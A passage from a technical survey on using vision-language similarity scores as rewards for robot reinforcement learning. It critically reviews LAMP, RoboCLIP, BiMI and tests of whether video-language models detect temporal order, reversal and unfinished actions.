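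Among the first five styles, relevant verbs with varied synonyms for the correct noun worked best, and the plain "Pick up" sentences also did well, but the differences were not large. Adeniji and colleagues took this as a sign that LAMP is robust to the choice of instructions. The test was weaker than it appears, though, because some of the supposedly wrong sentences were nearly right. The list of irrelevant verbs includes "The [NOUN] is seized" and "Maneuver the end effector to lift up the [NOUN]", which are close to "pick up", and the list of random nouns for a bag includes "lunch bag".

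The Shakespeare comparison is cleaner, because nothing in those lines describes a task on the table. Adeniji and colleagues ran it with and without the novelty bonus:

| Pretraining reward | Instructions to pick things up | Lines from *Hamlet* |
|---|---|---|
| R3M's score alone | Similar to *Hamlet* | Similar to instructions |
| R3M's score and novelty bonus | Clearly better than *Hamlet* | Much worse than without the bonus |

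So without the bonus, there is no sign that the sentence's meaning mattered. The policy might still learn something useful from a score for "Tush, tush", because R3M's predictor tends to favour actions that change the picture, as seen with random sentences in the *LIV* experiments. A robot that changes the picture will probably move its arm and knock into objects, which gives the world model something to learn from.

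Adeniji and colleagues argue that meaning starts to matter once the novelty bonus widens the range of things the robot tries. The robot then needs a reason to concentrate on some of them, and a score for a relevant instruction can provide one. This is plausible, but it does not fully explain the bottom right cell, where adding the bonus to the Shakespeare reward made the results much worse. In a separate comparison of weights, novelty alone ($\alpha=1$) and instruction scores alone ($\alpha=0$) performed about equally well, and the mixture did best. If irrelevant sentences merely failed to guide exploration, mixing them with novelty should have given roughly the result of novelty alone. Perhaps the two rewards favored conflicting behaviors. With one task and three seeds, chance is also a serious possibility.

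The results with ZeST, like the top row, suggest that pretraining does not require a score that can recognise the finished state. When Adeniji and colleagues replaced R3M's score with the ZeST reward, pretraining worked reasonably well on the cup task, and they report similar performance on further tasks in a later version of the paper. Yet in the kitchen test by Cui and colleagues, using sentences to pick out completed tasks had worked no better than chance.

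A good part of LAMP's benefit over training from scratch probably comes from practice with objects under almost any varied reward. The meaning of the sentences may also help, and the main evidence for this is the bottom row of the table. A run with a randomly initialised score predictor, which would have no learned information about language or objects, would have helped to separate the two effects. Later experiments, in which novelty bonuses alone sometimes beat alignment rewards, are another reason to be cautious about crediting the sentences' meaning.

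### Why a noisy reward can still help exploration

The general argument for LAMP does not depend on the results of these comparisons. A pretraining reward only has to make useful behaviour more common than it would otherwise be, because the second stage can correct the mistakes, whereas a reward for the final task has to rank success above anything else the policy might do.

In the lid example, a score of 0.9 for hovering and 1.0 for success can keep a policy from learning to finish. During pretraining, the robot could still learn from the same score to grasp the lid and carry it to the pot. It then has to learn only the last few centimetres from the task reward, and it gets that far often enough to do so. An alignment score might be good enough for pretraining if it is higher for the right scene or the right kind of motion. It could still do harm if it led the robot to learn a habit that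 it later had to unlearn, such as sweeping objects off the table.

*SENSEI* provides some independent support, although its reward is not an alignment score. Sancaktar and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the more interesting image from each pair, trained a reward model on the choices, and combined this reward with the same disagreement bonus that LAMP uses. At a simulated desk with a drawer, buttons and blocks, the robot interacted more with most of the objects than it did with Plan2Explore alone, when it mostly stretched its arm, the sort of empty novelty that Adeniji and colleagues had in mind. *LiFT* (2023) uses a related design, in which a language model proposes tasks and a vision-language model rewards the agent for completing them, and also reports better results than earlier unsupervised methods.

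Sancaktar and colleagues also tested their reward without the novelty bonus, in a video game where the player has to fetch a key and open a chest. The agent often brought the key to the chest and then hovered beside it. Staying there earned a high reward at every step, while opening the chest ended the episode. With the bonus, the agent earned the game's own reward for completing the task much more often. So besides making a robot explore more of the room, a novelty bonus can get it past a near miss that earns too much of the other reward, since staying in the same place eventually stops being novel.

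The computing time for pretraining is easier to justify when more tasks share it. R3M has to score every frame of practice, and larger models would be slower. In the later version of the LAMP paper, pretraining for 300,000 steps took 60 to 72 hours on Nvidia A100 hardware, nearly four times as long as fine-tuning on a single task, which took 16 to 19 hours for 100,000 steps.

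## RoboCLIP and the single score for a whole episode

LAMP scores every frame of an episode, so the noise in those scores becomes part of the reward. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead scores each episode once, after it ends. It compares a video of the whole episode with either a sentence describing the task or a video of someone doing it, and gives the resulting score as a single reward at the last step.

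### One reward per episode

RoboCLIP computes its scores with S3D, a video network with a matching text encoder, which Sontakke and colleagues kept frozen. An episode lasts 128 steps, with one camera image per step. S3D takes 32 frames, so RoboCLIP keeps only 32 of the 128 images. If these are evenly spaced, only one comes from the last four steps, when a lid might come to rest.

The video encoder turns the 32 frames into an embedding $\mathbf{z}^v$. The task description becomes an embedding $\mathbf{z}^d$, through the text encoder if it is a sentence and through the video encoder if it is a demonstration. With $T$ as the final step, the reward is

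$$r_T=\mathbf{z}^v\cdot\mathbf{z}^d,\qquad r_t=0\ \text{ for all } t<T$$

CLIP's cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two embeddings, but RoboCLIP's dot product does not, so a video with a longer embedding can get a higher reward even if it matches the description less well. If the description's embedding is (3, 4), a video embedding of (0.3, 0.4) points in the same direction and gets a reward of 2.5, while one of (4, 3) points in a different direction and gets 24.

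Sontakke and colleagues call this reward sparse because it comes only once per episode. Unlike RLBench's completion check, it also scores failed attempts, so the learning algorithm can favour the better of two failures.

### What S3D learned from narrated videos

S3D was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of more than 1.2 million narrated YouTube videos, most of them instructional. Sontakke and colleagues chose it because the videos show people from a third-person view, the same view their simulated cameras have of the robot. None of the videos show robots handling objects.

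The narration often describes something that is not on screen. *HowTo100M* (2019), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that only 51% of 400 clips checked showed at least one object or action from the caption. *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos* (Miech, Laptev and colleagues, 2019) introduces a contrastive loss that tolerates this mismatch. For each 3.2-second clip $x$, the loss accepts any of five narrations $y_1,\ldots,y_5$ as a match: the clip's own and the four nearest in time.

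$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y_k)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y_k)}+\sum_{(x',y')\in\mathcal{N}}e^{f(x')\cdot g(y')}}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the video and text encoders, and $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of mismatched pairs from the same batch. The loss is low if any one of the five narrations scores well. HowTo100M's captions last four seconds on average, so five of them cover about 20 seconds. A clip of a hand reaching for a lid can therefore count as a match for "put the lid on", even if the lid doesn't touch the pot until several seconds later.

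The encoders also lose some detail. The text encoder processes each word separately and keeps only the largest value of each feature across the words, so "put the lid on the pot" and "put the pot on the lid" get the same embedding. Miech and colleagues found that this worked better on average than more elaborate language models and concluded that matching the main keywords is usually enough. The video encoder averages its features over the clip, which dilutes whatever happens in the last few frames.

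### What the matrix shows

Before training any policies, Sontakke and colleagues tested whether S3D could match videos of Meta-World's simulated robot to task descriptions. They collected ten videos per task, with varying true rewards, and scored them against the descriptions of all the tasks. Each task's set of videos scored highest against its own description.

The paper describes the matrix in two ways. The figure's caption calls its entries similarities between videos and descriptions. If so, S3D only had to recognise that a video contains a drawer rather than a button. Sontakke and colleagues note that it identified all the objects correctly.

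The main text instead describes each entry as a correlation between the scores and the true rewards. This is a harder test, because videos of the same task presumably show the same objects, so recognising the objects would not be enough to do well. But a score could still correlate strongly with the true rewards without separating successes from near misses. Suppose four videos show an idle arm with a true reward of 1, three show near misses with a reward of 8, and three show successes with a reward of 10. A score of 0 for the idle arm and 1 for everything else has a correlation of 0.98 with these rewards. Ten videos is also a very small sample. At that size, two unrelated quantities will have a correlation beyond ±0.63 about one time in twenty.

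So the matrix is reasonable evidence that the score identifies the right task, but it gives little evidence about whether the score distinguishes a finished attempt from a nearly finished one.

### Three tasks from sentences

The next experiment used sentences to train policies for closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button. The sentence for the door was "robot closing black box", which describes the door's appearance without naming it. The policies first learned from RoboCLIP's reward alone. Sontakke and colleagues then measured the policies' performance, which they call zero-shot, before training them further on the simulator's true reward.

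The RoboCLIP paper compares its method with two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. Both train a classifier to distinguish the states in a demonstration from the states the robot reaches, and reward the robot for states that resemble the demonstration. Each received one demonstration, recorded as exact states instead of video. Before fine-tuning, RoboCLIP's policies earned more than twice as much true reward as the GAIL and AIRL policies, and could already complete all three tasks.

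GAIL and AIRL had better information about the scene, but they normally need many demonstrations, while RoboCLIP used S3D, which was trained on over a million videos. The result is good evidence that pretraining can make up for missing demonstrations, but weaker evidence that the score can recognise success, because all three tasks consist of pushing something until it stops. A policy that learns to push in the right direction will usually finish them even if the reward doesn't mark the end.

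On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug or opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object but failed to complete the task. Sontakke and colleagues then fine-tuned these policies on one demonstration that included the robot's actions, which raised their rewards by about 200%. The robot had apparently learned to approach the object from the score, and learned how to finish the task from the demonstration.

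### Learning from one video

For Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen that looks less like S3D's training data, Sontakke and colleagues replaced the sentence with a single video of the robot doing the task. The tasks were moving a kettle, opening a sliding cabinet and opening a hinged one. RoboCLIP learned all three, while the GAIL and AIRL policies mostly did not touch the objects.

The policies also copied the style of the demonstrations. The demonstration for the hinged cabinet included a twirl of the wrist. The trained robot twirled its wrist too, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Sontakke and colleagues suggest that S3D's embeddings capture kinds of motion even in scenes where they don't capture meaning. Here the copied motion happened to open the door, but a robot could presumably also earn a high score by making the right movement next to the cabinet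 without opening it.

RoboCLIP could also use demonstrations from outside the robot's environment. With cartoon clips of a hand pressing a button and opening a drawer, and a phone video of a person opening a fridge, it achieved two to three times the zero-shot performance of GAIL and AIRL on the corresponding Meta-World tasks.

In another test, Sontakke and colleagues took the embedding of a video of a robot pressing a red button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". A policy trained with rewards based on the result learned to close the drawer, and it scored higher zero-shot than one trained with the sentence alone. This suggests that the embedding stores the motion and the object separately enough to swap one object for another. The swap doesn't require any information about whether the drawer has closed.

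### Ablations and limits

Using several demonstrations worked less well than using one. Adding two dot products is the same as taking one dot product with the sum of the demonstrations' embeddings:

$$\mathbf{z}^{d_1}\cdot\mathbf{z}^v+\mathbf{z}^{d_2}\cdot\mathbf{z}^v=(\mathbf{z}^{d_1}+\mathbf{z}^{d_2})\cdot\mathbf{z}^v$$

The policy is therefore rewarded for matching a blend, and Sontakke and colleagues point out that a blend of two successful videos may not match any successful attempt.

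RoboCLIP also tested CLIP on the last image of each episode, which performed very poorly. The paper attributes this to the lack of motion information in a still image. That may be right, although a lid on a pot would be easiest to see in the last image. The CLIP version also used a sentence where the main kitchen experiment used a video, so the comparison changes more than one thing.

The most important limitation is that Sontakke and colleagues chose which policies to test using the true reward, which a real robot would not have. They trained for a fixed number of steps and then picked the version that scored best on that reward. If a policy learned to finish the task and later drifted into a near miss, they would have selected the earlier version. The experiments were also all in simulation, according to *Once is enough* (2023), a USC Viterbi news article about the project.

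### What paying once changes

A single reward per episode removes one of the incentives to hover, because the robot can no longer collect a reward at every step by putting off success. RoboCLIP also runs the video model only once per episode, which saves a lot of computing time.

But a near miss can still score too high. If whole episodes get the scores from the earlier lid example, with 0.9 for hovering and 1.0 for success, lowering the lid is worth the risk only if it works more than six times in seven.

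Averaging over the video probably shrinks the gap between a success and a near miss. In a rough model, the episode's score is the average of 32 frame scores. If the two attempts differ only in the last two frames, which each score 1.0 in the success and 0.45 in the near miss, their episode scores differ by only 0.034.

The policy also gets no information about which frame mattered. If two episodes differ only in their last eight steps, the learning algorithm will still tend to make all 128 actions of the better one more likely. The irrelevant differences average out, but only over many episodes. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism of success-or-failure rewards for whole attempts, which are easy to judge but slow to learn from, in *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL*.

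This seems to matter more for some tasks than others. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt RoboCLIP with a newer video model, ViCLIP, and added its score to the ordinary task reward. Average success on ten Meta-World tasks was 51%, compared with 44% for the task reward alone. The advantage is modest, given five runs per task and large differences between runs. Success was zero on two of the tasks, hammering a nail and pulling an object with a stick.

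The rebuilt RoboCLIP passed the benchmark's success threshold on two of nine longer tasks with a simulated humanoid, such as walking and sitting. MVR, which uses video scores to train a reward for every step, passed it on six. Luo and colleagues think one score per episode is a useful hint when episodes are short and involve a single object, but long tasks need more frequent guidance. MVR also uses several camera angles, so rewarding every step may not explain the whole difference.

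### Weaker results and unstable scores

In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) later tested RoboCLIP as the only reward on three Meta-World tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. They used the version that takes a sentence instead of a video demonstration, and it performed poorly on all three. A faulty implementation probably doesn't explain this, since they got the code from RoboCLIP's developers, two of whom, Jesse Zhang and Erdem Bıyık, also worked on *RL-VLM-F*. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the lack of a video demonstration.

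The set-up, though, used a different learning algorithm and camera view, and the gripper started close to the object. Starting close removes most of the approach, which may be the part that a robot learns best from RoboCLIP's score. The tasks also require more than a push in roughly the right direction.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports that in its reimplementation of RoboCLIP with video demonstrations, the raw scores of successful videos of the same Meta-World task differed by up to three orders of magnitude. This may be partly because the dot product is sensitive to the length of an embedding. Sontakke and colleagues had noticed a related problem with their own scores, which were so low in absolute terms that switching to the true reward sometimes made training unstable.

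The reimplementation rescaled the scores for each task. The experimenters compared a demonstration with every 32-frame section of three successful videos, set the 5th percentile of the scores to 0 and the 95th to 1, and clipped anything outside that range to 0 or 1. Rescaling keeps the rewards at a manageable size for the learning algorithm, but it cannot rank a success above a near miss that had a higher raw score. If both score above the 95th percentile, they get the same reward.

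Even with rescaling, RoboCLIP's policies had no success on any of four Meta-World tasks, which included putting a nut on a peg and closing a box. Policies trained with the true reward peaked at around 60–80% success. Most of the other pretrained reward models in the comparison also failed on these tasks.

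## What happens to the score when behaviour is reversed, reordered or left unfinished

It is hard to tell from RoboCLIP's failures on harder tasks which errors in its score caused them. A more direct test is to take a video and a sentence that match, change one so that they no longer match, and check whether the score falls. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran tests like this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, then measured how the errors affected learning.

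The agents practised in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game about escaping from rooms full of hazards; in Minigrid, where they had to touch objects in a set order; and in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. None of these involves robot manipulation, so the effects may well differ in size for a robot arm. But the reward is of a familiar kind, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the agent's behaviour and of an instruction.

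### Changing the video or the instruction

Each agent followed a walkthrough of instructions such as "climb down the middle ladder", one at a time. Huang and colleagues tested two ways of scoring its progress. Pixl2R compared the instruction with the current frame only, while ELLM- compared it with the changes over recent frames. Both used CLIP, which the researchers had trained further on expert play because the games look very different from photographs.

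They argue that such scores have two weaknesses. The first, which they call state entanglement, is that similarity depends more on shared words and objects than on changes in the state of the world. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" have nearly the same words but very different outcomes. The second, composition insensitivity, is that the score depends too little on whether the agent has done every part of an instruction in the right order. An agent told to pick up a tool and then fix a machine may score highly just for picking up the tool.

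The table shows the main edits, applied to the lid example.

| Edit | Video | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the video | The lid comes off the pot | "Put the lid on the pot" |
| Negate the instruction | The lid goes on the pot | "Do not put the lid on the pot" |
| Swap the order | The lid goes on, then the stove is lit | "Light the stove, then put the lid on" |
| Cut the video short | The lid goes on | "Put the lid on, then light the stove" |

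In all three games, the edited pairs still received high scores, even though CLIP's extra training had included similar edited pairs as examples of mismatches.

Some of these results are more worrying than others. Pixl2R receives only one frame at a time, so it could not have detected the order of events. Language models often have trouble with negation, and few people tell a robot what not to do. Huang and colleagues also paired some videos of two steps with an instruction that described only the first, and it is debatable whether a high score is wrong there. The test with shortened videos matters most for detecting the moment of success, because a shortened video resembles a near miss.

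### How early the reward arrives

To see when the errors occur during training, Huang and colleagues measured the step offset, the distance in steps between the state that earned the reward and the true goal state:

$$\text{offset}=t_{\text{goal}}-t_{\text{reward}}$$

If the lid comes to rest at frame 10 and the reward arrives at frame 7, the offset is +3, a false positive. A negative offset means that the agent had already reached the goal but the reward model had failed to detect it. The researchers found many positive offsets, and in Minigrid many negative ones too, probably because its abstract shapes differ so much from CLIP's original training images. Montezuma's Revenge has a fixed camera, so they could map the rewards by location there instead. Agents collected rewards across large parts of the rooms, even for falling off cliffs.

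Early rewards do extra harm in this set-up because the system moves on to the next instruction once the total reward for the current one reaches 2.0. An agent that hovers near the goal and scores 0.8 per step reaches that total in three steps. The system then starts rewarding it for the next instruction, although it never completed the previous one.

The reward models had performed much better on test data. In Crafter, about 98% of the pairs they accepted were true matches, yet the agents did badly. Huang and colleagues blame the unfamiliar situations that agents get into during training. The rarity of success probably also contributes. Suppose a model accepts 97% of successes and 1.5% of failures. If half the test clips show a success, more than 98% of the clips it accepts are correct. But if an agent early in training succeeds in only one clip out of a thousand, about 6% of the clips the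 same model accepts are correct.

### Worse than no alignment reward

A comparison with DEIR, a bonus for novel observations that uses no instructions, prompted the paper. Averaged over the three games, agents trained with Pixl2R scored 49% below agents trained with DEIR, and those trained with ELLM- scored 41% below. Both also did worse in every game than agents that had only the game's own sparse reward.

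Much of the average gap comes from Minigrid, where the two alignment rewards were 78% and 65% below DEIR, compared with only 18% and 14% in Montezuma's Revenge. In Crafter, the instructions were partly at fault. The researchers wrote a fixed list of steps for mining a diamond, and it didn't cover what to do when zombies attacked.

Agents trained on the alignment rewards combined with DEIR still performed 38% and 27% below agents trained on DEIR alone. LAMP, by contrast, benefited from mixing a novelty reward with R3M's noisy scores, but it dropped those scores before the final training on the task.

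### False positives against false negatives

A learned reward has many faults at once, so Huang and colleagues also built artificial rewards from the game's internal state, where they could control the errors. One version omitted the reward for a given percentage of subgoals. Another rewarded every subgoal but also gave a small one-off bonus of 0.1 at locations covering the same percentage of the map. These false positives hurt learning more than the missing rewards did. The comparison is not quite even, though, because a tenth of the map includes far more locations than there are subgoals in a tenth of the total.

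Another experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge and gave most of the agents a novelty bonus, random network distillation. Agents with the bonus and no instruction rewards had a success rate of 100%. Adding accurate instruction rewards kept it at 100% and sped up learning slightly. When the reward model also gave small rewards for coming close to a subgoal, the success rate fell to 73.3%. When it rewarded subgoals in any order, the rate was 16.7%. Those agents kept heading for the exit door without the key, because walking towards the door, the last instruction on the list, already earned a reward.

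Huang and colleagues treat the run without instruction rewards as an extreme case of false negatives, in which the reward model misses every success. On that reading, this did less harm than rewarding near misses. But false negatives do little harm only if the agent has another way to reach the goal, and in that run the novelty bonus provided one. Without either kind of reward the success rate was zero, and accurate instruction rewards alone raised it to 100%.

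*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a study of language models, supports this qualification. It trained models with a checker that rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. Progress was slow at first, but one model switched to Chinese and improved from there. However, if a checker rejects all answers in some subject, the model has nothing to learn from and cannot improve in that subject.

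### The argument from pessimism

Why should overrating a state be worse than underrating it? Huang and colleagues take their explanation from Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest total of discounted future reward that any policy can expect from state $s$, and let $h(s)$ be a guess at it, which an alignment score could supply. The learner gets the task's own reward plus a share of the guess for the next state $s'$, and looks less far ahead:

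$$\tilde r=r+(1-\beta)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\beta\gamma$$

The number $\beta$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the learner relies on the guess. At $\beta=1$ it ignores the guess and faces the original problem. The guess is pessimistic if, in every state, looking one step ahead gives a value at least as high:

$$\max_a\big(r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')]\big)\ \ge\ h(s)$$

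Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma=0.95$. When the lid is leaning against the pot's handle, the robot needs ten steps to succeed because it has to pick the lid up again, so the state's true value is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. But the state looks one step away from success, so the guess is 0.95. Even if the guesses for all later states are correct, looking one step ahead gives 0.60, which is less than 0.95, so this one overrated state is enough to break the condition.

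Cheng and colleagues show that the error caused by using the guess is at most

$$(1-\beta)\gamma\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\right]\right)$$

where $\tilde V^*$ is the best value achievable with the altered reward. The left-hand sum is the cost of guessing too low, counted along the path of the best policy $\pi^*$. The right-hand sum is the cost of guessing too high, counted in the states that the learner's own policy $\pi$ visits. With a pessimistic guess, the right-hand sum is never above zero. With an overrated state, it can grow during training, because the reward draws the learner to that state and it then visits it more often. Nothing similar happens with an underrated state.

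This makes the asymmetry plausible but does not prove it for any particular reward, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the error, and a higher limit need not mean slower learning. Pessimism is also not enough, since a guess of zero everywhere is pessimistic but leaves the robot with only the sparse reward. A useful score has to rise on the way to the goal without overstating the robot's progress.

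### Paying for the score or for its changes

The harm from a near miss also depends on how the system turns scores into rewards. Suppose the lid attempt's score rises by 0.1 per step, and the robot receives the current score as its reward at each step. Placing the lid at step 10 ends the episode with a total reward of $0.1+0.2+\dots+1.0=5.5$. If the robot instead holds the lid above the pot, where the score is 0.8, from step 8 to step 50, it receives 2.8 over the first seven steps and 0.8 in each of the other 43. The total is 37.2, almost seven times as much, even though the score ranks every frame correctly.

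Rewarding only changes in the score, $r_t=s_t-s_{t-1}$, removes this incentive. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total reward is the final score minus the starting one. With a starting score of zero, the robot receives a total of 1.0 for placing the lid and 0.8 for hovering, however long it hovers.

This doesn't correct an overrated near miss, though. Hovering still earns 0.8 without the risk of dropping the lid.

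Discounting brings back part of the original problem, as *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) points out. With later changes worth less, the total over $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(s_{t+1}-s_t)=\gamma^{T-1}s_T-s_0+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}s_t$$

The last sum grows when the robot reaches a high score early and stays there. The paper concludes that a robot will hurry to a state of high progress and stall. This conclusion is too strong for the lid example, where at $\gamma=0.95$ placing the lid earns 0.80 and hovering earns 0.67. But if careful placement takes 20 steps, with the score rising by 0.05 at each step, it earns only 0.64, less than the 0.67 for a quick near miss.

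A standard correction, potential-based reward shaping, rewards the robot with $\gamma s_{t+1}-s_t$ at each step. If the score counts as zero once the episode is over, the discounted sum of these rewards is $-s_0$ for every attempt, whatever the robot does. They therefore cannot change which policy is best, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999, though they can speed up learning. For the same reason, they cannot define the goal, so the robot needs a separate reward for success. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this method in Meta-World and Franka Kitchen, combining a score learned from a model's preferences between pairs of images with a sparse reward for reaching the goal. *RARM* (2026) also rewards changes in estimated progress and adds a separate success signal. Both methods still need a way to recognise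 the moment of success.

### BiMI's threshold and penalty

Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious reward called BiMI, short for binary mutual information. It pays for an instruction only once, when the similarity passes a high threshold, and then moves on to the next instruction. It also pays less for instructions that pass the threshold suspiciously often:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}\{p(l\mid\tau)\ge\hat q\}-p(l),\,0\big)$$

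Here $p(l\mid\tau)$ is the similarity score for instruction $l$ and recent behaviour $\tau$, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the score reaches the threshold $\hat q$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p(l)$ is the share of steps at which the instruction's score reached the threshold in the previous round of training. When the score reaches the threshold, the reward is 0.98 for an instruction that did so at 2% of steps in the previous round and 0.70 for one that did so at 30%.

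The threshold is set from the scores of known matching pairs and is meant to accept at least 90% of true matches. But the published pseudocode uses the 90th percentile of those scores, which would accept only about 10% of true matches. The 10th percentile would meet the aim, and the measured acceptance rates of about 95% or more suggest that the experiments used a threshold closer to that.

The results below are on a different scale for each game, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

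| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR (novelty) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI and DEIR | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI and DEIR | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

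BiMI roughly tripled Pixl2R's result in Minigrid, but DEIR alone was still well ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, BiMI made little difference on its own, but combined with DEIR it beat DEIR alone by more than 50%. The researchers suggest that rare but more reliable rewards mark a few points along the route, and novelty keeps the agent exploring between them.

In Crafter, BiMI made both alignment rewards worse. Agents have to drink water repeatedly to survive, and the penalty for frequent success discourages this. Using the threshold without the penalty improved the two rewards slightly, to 10.7 and 11.1, still far below the 16.8 that agents reached without any instructions.

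The threshold is probably the easiest part to apply to robots, since a robot needs to put a lid on a pot only once. *VLAW* (2026), which trains a robot policy, found direct yes-or-no judgements of success too optimistic. Requiring a probability above 0.8 for "yes" substantially reduced false positives in a check on 40 attempts.

### Do video-language models detect temporal order?

BiMI filters the score but does not change the model that produces it. Researchers outside robotics have tested whether such models respond to the order of events at all.

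Bagad, Tapaswi and Snoek (2023), in *Test of Time*, made simple animations to test seven video-language models. In one, a red circle appears before a yellow one. For each animation, the models had to choose between the correct sentence and one with the two events swapped. All seven scored between 46% and 52%, where guessing gives 50%. Six of them did well on a control task with a single event, so unfamiliar images don't explain their failure. Bagad and colleagues blame the contrastive loss, which a model can usually satisfy just by recognising objects or scenes.

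One of the seven, VideoCLIP, builds on features from S3D, the network behind RoboCLIP. Bagad and colleagues trained it further, using examples with swapped events as mismatches. Its accuracy rose from 49.6% to 85.7% on one dataset of real videos, where the two events were on average 58.8 seconds apart, but only from 48.1% to 66.5% on another, where the average gap was 6.4 seconds. Events close together tend to look alike, which makes their order harder to learn, and a hovering lid and a resting lid may be only a fraction of a second apart.

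*Paxion* (Wang, Blume and colleagues, 2023) introduced ActionBench, a test that uses real videos of everyday actions. InternVideo, one of the models whose scores Adeniji and colleagues had found too noisy, picked the original over the reversed video 46% and 48% of the time on two datasets. People did so 78% and 90% of the time. InternVideo also had trouble choosing between a book "falling" and "rising", yet it and the two other models tested were much better at rejecting captions that named the wrong object. These results fit the diagnosis of state entanglement.

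Larger and newer models have not removed the problem. *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models that answer in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91.3% of spatial anomalies, such as inserted objects, but only 30.6% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames, compared with 97% for people. In another model family, increasing the size from 7 to 72 billion parameters raised spatial detection from 19.3% to 56.2% but left temporal detection at about 3%. Models described a reversed video of a melting candle as ordinary melting. *ArrowGEV* (2026) found that a model asked to locate "opening a door" would still mark a segment when the video was reversed and showed the door closing.

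Sethuraman and colleagues also tested unfinished behaviour by removing an action from a video and presenting the rest as complete. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked to summarise what was visible, it avoided adding unseen events in 38% of cases, compared with 78% for people. A model that fills in the expected ending could easily credit a robot with a step it skipped.

An encoder's sensitivity to reversal seems to depend a good deal on its training objective. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) compared how strongly video encoders separate a clip from its reverse and whether they represent, say, a reversed clip of pushing as pulling. On a combined measure, the V-JEPA models, which learn by predicting missing parts of a video's representation, scored nine times as high as VideoPrism, which learns contrastively. The paper attributes the gap to contrastive training, which often treats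 altered versions of a clip as matches and so teaches the encoder to ignore their differences in time.

Training data can also force a model to use the order of frames. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a clip of an object speeding up with its reverse, in which the object slows down, and gives the two clips opposite labels. Both contain the same frames, so a model cannot learn the labels from the frames alone. Training on 4,000 synthetic clips built on this principle raised the average accuracy of three recent models on four motion benchmarks by 4.9 to 7.6 points. The same training with shuffled frames changed the average by less than one point, which is good evidence that the models had learned to use the order.

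These models answer questions in text, while most alignment scores come from comparing embeddings. The newest evidence on embeddings comes from *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (Oyama, Lienhart and Satoh, 2026), which tested Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B on 990 clips and their reversed copies. The average cosine similarity between a clip and its reverse was 0.951, and the model chose the version that matched the sentence 62.8% of the time. Its embeddings of the sentences describing the two versions were more than twice as far apart as its embeddings of the videos, so the weakness was mostly in how it embedded video.

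Oyama and colleagues added a loss that compares each clip directly with its own reverse. For a sentence $l$, let $m=s(\text{clip},l)-s(\text{reverse},l)$ be the margin by which the correct clip wins, and let $\tilde m$ be the corresponding margin for the sentence that describes the reversed clip. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\left[\log\!\big(1+e^{-m/\tau}\big)+\log\!\big(1+e^{-\tilde m/\tau}\big)\right]$$

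and it falls as both margins grow. Together with a term that kept the embeddings close to their original values, this raised accuracy to 72.0% without harming ordinary video search. Without either addition, similar training reached 68.7% and made ordinary search worse.

Detecting reversal is in one way easier than recognising the moment of success. Reversing the lid video moves every frame to a new position, while a near miss may differ from a success only in the last frame. But a model that does badly at reversal could still recognise a resting lid from a single clear image. Training on reversed clips may therefore make a score respond better to the direction of movement without making it rise at frame 10.

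## Video-Language Critic and the ranking loss over time

Oyama and colleagues trained a model to prefer a clip to its own reverse. A ranking loss applies a similar idea within a single video by penalising a model for scoring an earlier frame of a successful attempt above a later one. In *Video-Language Critic*, Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2025) combined such a loss with contrastive training to build VLC, a reward model for robots that they first released in 2024.

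Video-Language Critic (VLC) is meant to separate what a robot should do from how it should do it. How to do a task depends on the particular robot, but what to do can be learned from videos of other robots. VLC therefore learns only from videos and captions, without any record of the actions.

### Reading the frames together with the caption

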